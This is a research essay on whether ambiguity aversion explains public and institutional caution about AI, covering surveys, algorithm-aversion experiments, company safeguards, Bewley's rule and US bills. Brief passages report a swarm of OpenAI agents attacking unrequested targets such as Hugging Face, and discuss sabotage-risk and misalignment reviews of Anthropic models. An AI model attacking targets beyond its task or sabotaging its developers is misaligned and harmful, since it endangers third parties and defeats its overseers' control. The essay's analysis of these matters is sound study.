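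*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked Swedes when they expected various AI developments. Their answers varied widely and matched neither the catastrophists' forecasts nor the enthusiasts'. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence to arrive later, though the link was weak. Feeling competent might have made them calmer, but they may simply have different beliefs about the technology.

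### Worried people who use AI anyway

More than a billion people use AI, and its use has grown quickly in the United States. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and 24% now use them daily. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI became more negative as they used it more.

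Many people must therefore both worry about AI and use it. In the Pew survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly and 49% used chatbots, so at least 12% of adults were in both groups. The true overlap is probably much larger.

Ambiguity aversion can explain why people use AI routinely but also worry about it and support slowing it down. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe risks little and soon finds out whether the answer was good, so after a few weeks they have a fair idea of how often it fails. People can't learn the odds of transformative AI through this kind of trial and error.

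However, the combination also makes sense for someone who isn't averse to unknown odds, because one person's choice barely affects how fast AI develops. Suppose someone accepts the 20% forecast of catastrophe from the running example, where success and catastrophe are 500 units apart, and thinks that each of a billion users is responsible for a billionth of the danger. By giving up chatbots, they would gain 0.2 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.0000001 units, which is less than the value of almost any convenience.

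Familiarity with the tools does not seem to make people less worried about AI's wider effects. In the Pew survey, adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. People may feel competent to judge a chatbot's answers but not AI's effects on the country. Only 5% of adults thought chatbots hurt their own productivity, and 30% thought they helped.

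### What a vote for slowing down can mean

People with different beliefs and attitudes can all tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Suppose five people consider the AI system from the running example, where delay is worth 50. Unless the table says otherwise, each values success at 100 and catastrophe at −400, is neutral towards ambiguity, and puts the average chance of catastrophe at 8.7%.

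| Respondent | Difference from the others | Value of release | Wants delay? | Wants delay if the chance is known to equal their average estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | 56.7 | No | No |
| Pessimistic | Puts the chance at 12% | 40.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguity-averse | Hears forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20%, with *a* = 0.01 | 47.9 | Yes | No |
| Dreads catastrophe | Values it at −600 | 39.3 | Yes | Yes |
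| Fears losing their job | Values success at only 60 | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five want a delay, but only one wants it because the odds are unknown. Asking each for a probability would identify the pessimist but would not distinguish the other three who want a delay, because they would all say 8.7%.

Some surveys have asked about both the risks of AI and the pace of its development. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 400 US voters and 120 experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks, and whether progress should pause, slow down, continue or speed up. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked Americans about both a pause and the possibility that AI would cause human extinction. Such answers can show whether people who think disaster is more likely are also more willing to slow down,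 but not how confident people are in their likelihood ratings.

The ratings may also reflect some ambiguity aversion already. Medical researchers have found that people often judge ambiguous options pessimistically as well as avoiding them. *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs* cites a study in which people less tolerant of conflicting medical opinions saw cancer screening as less beneficial and more harmful. Similarly, an ambiguity-averse person who hears forecasts of 1%, 5% and 20% might tell a pollster 20%.

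Pessimism about AI's overall effect cannot explain all the support for slowing down. In the Pew survey, 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly, so at least 23% thought it was advancing too quickly without expecting it to be bad for society. Ambiguity aversion might be their reason, but they may also think a good technology would turn out better if schools, courts and employers had more time to adapt.

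### Dread, distrust, jobs and party

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an older explanation of why people fear some technologies more than the statistics seem to justify. In research he summarised in 1987, lay people rated many hazards on a range of qualities, which fell mostly into two groups. "Dread" covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. "Unknown risk" covered hazards that were new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to do harm. People wanted stricter regulation mainly for the hazards they dreaded.

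An AI catastrophe would probably rate highly on both. The second group resembles ambiguity, but Slovic's results suggest that dread would matter more for regulation, and people can dread a disaster whose odds they know. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This fits Slovic's account but is weak evidence for it, since people with almost any worry about AI would agree.

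Distrust may be a separate reason for caution. Pew found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024, although many more people now use the companies' products. Like the participant who suspects that the experimenter has rigged urn B, someone who distrusts a company may assume that the true odds are worse than it admits. An honest and well-informed company could change that belief without changing anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

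Party loyalty clearly affects some answers. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, and this explains the shifts far better than a change in how either party feels about unknown odds. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. Partisanship may explain much of that gap, but not why more than half of the president's own party agreed.

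Seven in ten Americans also told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce the number of jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He has a particular loss in mind and seems to think it likely. Ambiguity aversion is a poor explanation for this fear, because experiments suggest that people often prefer unknown odds when a loss is likely.

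### Do people dislike algorithms because of ambiguity?

Many people distrust an algorithm's predictions even after seeing it outperform humans, a tendency that the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2015. One possible reason is that people do not know how the algorithm works or when it will fail.

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* tested this idea with financial forecasts from a human analyst and a machine-learning one. Participants, who were paid according to their choices, liked ambiguity to a similar degree for both analysts and were similarly insensitive to changes in the likelihood that a forecast was accurate. They trusted the machine more because they expected it to be more accurate. Participants who were less sensitive to changes in likelihood relied less on these expectations when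 deciding whom to trust. Those who knew more about finance were also less sensitive.

This experiment found no general dislike of algorithms, and neither did Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that algorithm aversion is often stronger among specialists. Specialists may prefer to bet on their own judgement because they feel competent.

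When people reject algorithms, they may be looking for a chance of near-perfect accuracy. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people cared most about the first unit of a forecaster's error and progressively less about each further unit. For example, an algorithm might always be wrong by 4 points, while a human is exactly right half the time and wrong by 9 points the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 4.5 points. But if people's displeasure is the square root of the error, it is 2 for the algorithm and averages only 1.5 for the human. Someone who chooses the human for this reason is seeking variation rather than being cautious.

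Employees may also reject an algorithm to protect their reputations. In the *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) model, a worker overrides an algorithm even when the worker's own information is less accurate, and does so more as the algorithm becomes more uncertain. An observer could easily mistake this for ambiguity aversion, although the worker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Evidence of accuracy makes people more willing to use AI. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports an experiment in which 52.9% of respondents chose a human doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. When their own doctor told them that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by 48%, enough to turn an even split into 60–40. But that statement both raises the accuracy people expect and makes it less ambiguous, so the experiment cannot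 show which change persuaded them.

Research on news about other subjects suggests that admitting uncertainty does little to reduce trust. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported that people noticed when a figure came with a statement of uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, and mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. AI forecasters who give a range may therefore keep most of their credibility, even if the range makes some listeners more cautious.

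### Studies that come closer to a test

Hitsuwari and Takano (2025), in *Associating attitudes towards AI and ambiguity*, surveyed 554 Japanese participants about both attitudes. People who were less comfortable with ambiguity were more afraid of AI, and people who enjoyed complexity and novelty were more accepting of it. Those who preferred clear-cut answers scored higher on both fear and acceptance. These links were modest. The three traits and acceptance of AI together explained only 13% of the variation in fear. The questionnaire measured general discomfort with unclear situations, not how much people would give up for known odds, and anxious people may simply score highly on both discomfort with ambiguity and fear of AI.

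The closest experiment to Ellsberg's comparison concerns privacy. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 online participants choose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35. To get the personalised basket, they had to share their data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins later. Some knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A third of the participants faced a random surcharge with the same cost and odds instead of a leak.

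| Possible cost of using the AI | Chose the AI when the chance was 30% | Chose the AI when the chance was 10–50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random surcharge | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of data on their preferences | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of their gender, age and income | About 50% | 34% |

If the chance of a leak is 30%, the AI basket is worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average. If the chance may be as high as 50%, the basket is worth only 20 coins in the worst case. A maxmin participant would avoid the AI if they disliked a leak even slightly beyond the money it loses them. A participant who knew the chance was 30% would avoid it only if avoiding that extra harm was worth more than 6 coins to them. This could explain the last two rows.

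The first row is harder to explain. About half the participants turned down the AI at a known 30%, which suggests that they were risk-averse, so unknown odds with a worst case of 50% should have put off even more people. But the unknown odds made no significant difference. Ambiguity seems to have mattered only when people felt that someone might betray them, and participants in the leak conditions did report stronger feelings of betrayal. They may have been more averse to ambiguity from a source they distrusted, or they may have assumed that the chance of a leak was close to 50%, a possibility Erlei and colleagues raise. With about 100 people in each group, the fall from 50% to 42% could also be due to chance.

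Participants could then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, but those who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 on average. They bid almost as much when they knew the odds (17.3) as when they did not (18.3), so they were paying mostly for certainty rather than to escape ambiguity. Earlier research on privacy is also mixed. Sachs and Schnurr, whom Erlei and colleagues cite, found that people preferred not to know the odds of a privacy violation when the violation involved a loss.

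Warnings about AI catastrophe can change people's opinions, but that may not be enough to make them act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that experts' prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that people react badly to messages about extinction.

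*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard in March 2026, taken before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how confident they were. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. Confidence rose too, most of all among people whose estimates rose. Greater confidence should reduce ambiguity and so make an ambiguity-averse person less cautious, but higher estimates should make that person more cautious. The survey cannot separate these effects, and its participants had chosen to attend the event.

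Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would vary only how the chance of an AI catastrophe is described. One random group would learn that experts agree on 10%, another that they agree on a range from 1% to 19%, and another that half say 1% and half say 19%. Everyone would then give their own best estimate of the chance and say whether they wanted AI to slow down. If people with the same estimates were more likely to want a slowdown after hearing the range or the disagreement than after hearing 10%, ambiguity aversion would be a good explanation. A similar question about an unlikely benefit would help to separate ambiguity aversion from insensitivity.

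Such an experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of its three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 64% to 69%. That is about 4,200 people in total, fewer than Pew surveyed in February.

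## Governments and AI companies: precaution, waiting and rules for what cannot be ruled out

The reasons governments and AI companies publish for their actions on AI may not be their real motives, but they show how decision-makers treat unknown probabilities. Some act because they cannot rule out a harm, while others wait for proof or fund research.

### Acting on what nobody can exclude

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed a capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor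 on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard.

This followed from a general rule that Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below one. Like a maxmin regulator, the company only had to judge whether it could rule out the danger, not estimate how likely it was.

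OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called this a precautionary approach, and used almost the same words about its gpt-5-thinking model. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent was dangerous, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such safeguards.

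These are the clearest cases of companies acting on an unknown probability, but they are weak evidence of ambiguity aversion because the precautions may have cost little. In the running example, a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 4.3 units to a regulator who averages the three forecasts and 10 to a maxmin regulator. Both adopt it if it costs 3 and neither does if it costs 12, so their choices differ only when the cost is between 4.3 and 10. Anthropic expected the filters that check users' requests and the model's answers to add only moderate computing costs. It also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them, which would make sense even for an ambiguity-neutral company.

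The rule becomes more burdensome as models improve, because a company can rule out fewer capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developers, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

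Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy around safety roadmaps and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety levels appear only in an appendix, and another covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause development when the policy did not require it to. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

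Anthropic left more to its own judgement as it became less sure what its models could do, whereas ambiguity aversion should have made its policy stricter. Competition is one possible reason. OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that AI-driven research carried very little risk of catastrophe. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called the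 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

METR has a best guess but little evidence for it, like someone facing Keynes's second urn. It described this ambiguity but did not recommend how averse to it anyone should be.

### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and better alignment than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is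 not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

If extra time makes AI safer, a developer can want it without any dislike of unknown odds, even though a precaution with no incident behind it looks like ambiguity aversion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because developers can change the odds. Participants in Ellsberg's experiment cannot change the mix of balls in the urn. In the running example, where success and catastrophe are 500 units apart, a delay that loses 2 units is worthwhile if it lowers the average probability of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points.

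Amodei's views have also changed in the opposite direction from what ambiguity aversion would predict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. Less was known about the risks in 2023, so an ambiguity-averse person would have had at least as much reason to slow down then. Amodei favored slowing down only after he saw evidence of a specific danger and a use for the extra time.

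It is hard to judge how much the delay would set companies back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

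One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that with a public promise, an employee could easily expose such a trick.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. It had raised $81 billion in an IPO eleven days earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Shares can move for many reasons on a single day, but there is no sign that investors punished the company for its caution.

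### Waiting for proof

The US administration has resisted binding rules, though not mainly because it considers the odds unknown. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", which implies a probability close to zero. In November Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

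Officials who regard the odds as unknown can make a better case for waiting. In 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations. Under it, agencies may put off a rule when they lack data, but they have to weigh what they would learn by waiting against the harm that delay could do.

Waiting can make sense when officials will learn whether a danger is real before it can do harm. Suppose a rule has an unrecoverable cost of 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real, which has a known probability of 20%. Adopting the rule now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If officials would know after a year whether the danger was real, and nothing could go wrong in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18, because they would pay for the rule only if they needed it.

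If a real danger has a chance *h* of striking before the year is over, waiting is worth 18 × (1 − *h*), which falls below 10 once *h* exceeds about 44%. If the first convincing proof of the danger would be the disaster itself, *h* is 1 and waiting is worth nothing.

Ambiguity can favor either adopting the rule early or waiting. If forecasts of *h* run from 10% to 60%, an official who uses the 35% midpoint waits, because waiting is worth 11.7. With the same forecasts, a maxmin official adopts the rule, because waiting is worth only 7.2 in the worst case. If the cost of the rule is also unknown, between 5 and 40, the maxmin official waits, because the early rule could lose 20 while waiting is worth at least 4.8.

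### Bewley's status quo rule

The economist Truman Bewley provided the most general defence of doing nothing in *Knightian Decision Theory*, which he circulated in 1986 and published in 2002. Savage assumed that people can rank any two options, and Bewley dropped this assumption. In his model, a person with a set of priors C prefers option f to option g only if

E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every prior p in C.

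When the priors disagree, the person has no preference between the options. Bewley added an "inertia" assumption, under which the person then keeps the status quo until an alternative appears that is better under every prior.

Bewley's rule is different from ambiguity aversion, although both can lead to inaction. Under Bewley's rule, someone who already holds a ticket that pays if a red ball is drawn from urn B will not exchange it for a ticket on urn A, because urn B is the better bet if it holds more than 50 red balls. An ambiguity-averse person would gladly exchange it.

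The status quo therefore determines whether the AI regulator, whose forecasts disagree, chooses release or delay. It also affects whether the regulator wants the free safety test from the earlier example.

| Rule | Status quo is release | Status quo is delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley, no test available | Release | Delay |
| Bewley, free test available | Release without the test | Test, then decide |
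| Maxmin, no test available | Delay | Delay |
| Maxmin, free test available | Test, then decide | Test, then decide |

If companies may release systems by default, a regulator following Bewley's rule turns down a free test. The test would wrongly hold back a tenth of safe systems, so under the forecast of a 1% chance of catastrophe it is worth 94.1, slightly less than the 95 from immediate release. The test beats release only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 1.2%, so one credible forecaster with a lower estimate is enough to block it, just as the most pessimistic forecaster could block a release under the maxmin rule.

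If the law starts from a ban, the rule also keeps the ban in place, because a single forecast above 10% prevents release without a test. Bewley's model therefore supports a pause as readily as inaction, and supporters of either have to explain why their preferred starting point should count as the status quo. AI keeps changing even if a legislature leaves the law alone, since companies keep training stronger models. A company that wanted to keep things as they are would have to stop training them.

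### Paying to find out

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the regulators' problem an "evidence dilemma". According to the 2026 edition, AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave society exposed. In the example of the costly rule, officials make the first mistake when they spend 10 on a danger that is not real, and the second when they underestimate *h*.

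Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), propose a way round the dilemma. They make four assumptions:

- transformative AI could arrive within ten years;
- people are profoundly uncertain about its capabilities, its risks and benefits, and how best to govern it;
- a technology with such military and civilian importance will need some government oversight;
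- governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid overregulating for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they may need. They suggest reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure channels for sharing information with allies, legal definitions that officials can update faster than statutes, and the ability to test models before release. They expect taxpayers to pay most of the cost and companies to pay very little.

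They object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks it is supposed to address. This criticism is fair in general, but Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 was precautionary and quite specific about which capabilities triggered which safeguards.

Regulators may pay for information even if they are not averse to ambiguity. One who averages the three forecasts expects a value of 87.2 with the free test and 56.7 from releasing without it, so they would pay up to 30.5 for the test. A maxmin regulator would pay up to 27, because the test raises their worst case from 50 to 77. Since the ambiguity-neutral regulator would pay more, spending on evaluations is weak evidence of how much a government dislikes unknown odds.

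The essay's weakest point is its advice to hold back on regulation itself. If institutions take years to build, binding rules may too, and a government that waits until the need is clear may have well-informed officials with no law to enforce. American legislators have begun to write such rules, though none of the main bills had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of the bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

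| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

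Under Bewley's rule, the choice between the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act could matter more than any new evidence, because only the MONITOR Act would make "not released" the status quo for advanced models.

The bills may also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would start work in July 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2028.

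### China, money, votes and blame

Ambiguity aversion explains the 2025 safeguards best, because both companies said they were acting on a danger they could neither prove nor rule out. It explains the administration's stance and Anthropic's more flexible policy worst. It explains the delay and the bills moderately well by comparison, but several other pressures could account for them.

People on opposite sides cite competition with China more often than any other reason. Amodei says that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and rejects a full pause partly for that reason. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the American lead is far too short for the years of slowdown that real safety requires. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious,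 and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if China were determined to race, and then as slowly as he could without losing.

The disagreement is largely about how China would respond, which is also ambiguous. As in the race example, a maxmin government might hurry because it feared the rival more than the technology, so fear of losing to China can itself come from ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse government that considers China's plans unknown should value anything that makes them clearer, such as the incident hotline the White House has agreed with China.

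A reader of StanislavKrym's post showed that Anthropic's position also makes sense with definite odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. This argument holds only if Anthropic is the safer developer and staying in the race changes who develops the technology first, and a company has an obvious interest in believing both.

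A company's lobbying is easier to observe than its motives. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. An ambiguity-averse company that feared its own technology would not obviously want that. Six weeks later, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for stronger rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. This second proposal would burden Anthropic more than the first, though it would also bind its competitors.

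Electoral pressure fits the timing of government action better than a change in attitudes to unknown odds does. Experts disagreed about the odds of catastrophe both before and after the midterm campaign. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, in July, had a Republican sponsor who wanted uniform national rules that would not undermine American innovation. By December, after Democrats had won control of Congress in the midterms, the revised version left stronger state laws in place and that Republican no longer formally backed it. Congressman Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028.

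The administration has also done more than its rhetoric suggests, and it would have had little reason to if it treated catastrophe as a hoax. About five weeks before the midterms, President Trump signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

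Fear of blame can explain why a government would oppose regulation and still want auditors. Licensing would make officials answerable for every model they approved, while a voluntary audit leaves the company answerable. When the administration's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Jena students grew more cautious when they had to choose for others, but officials can leave the decision to somebody else.
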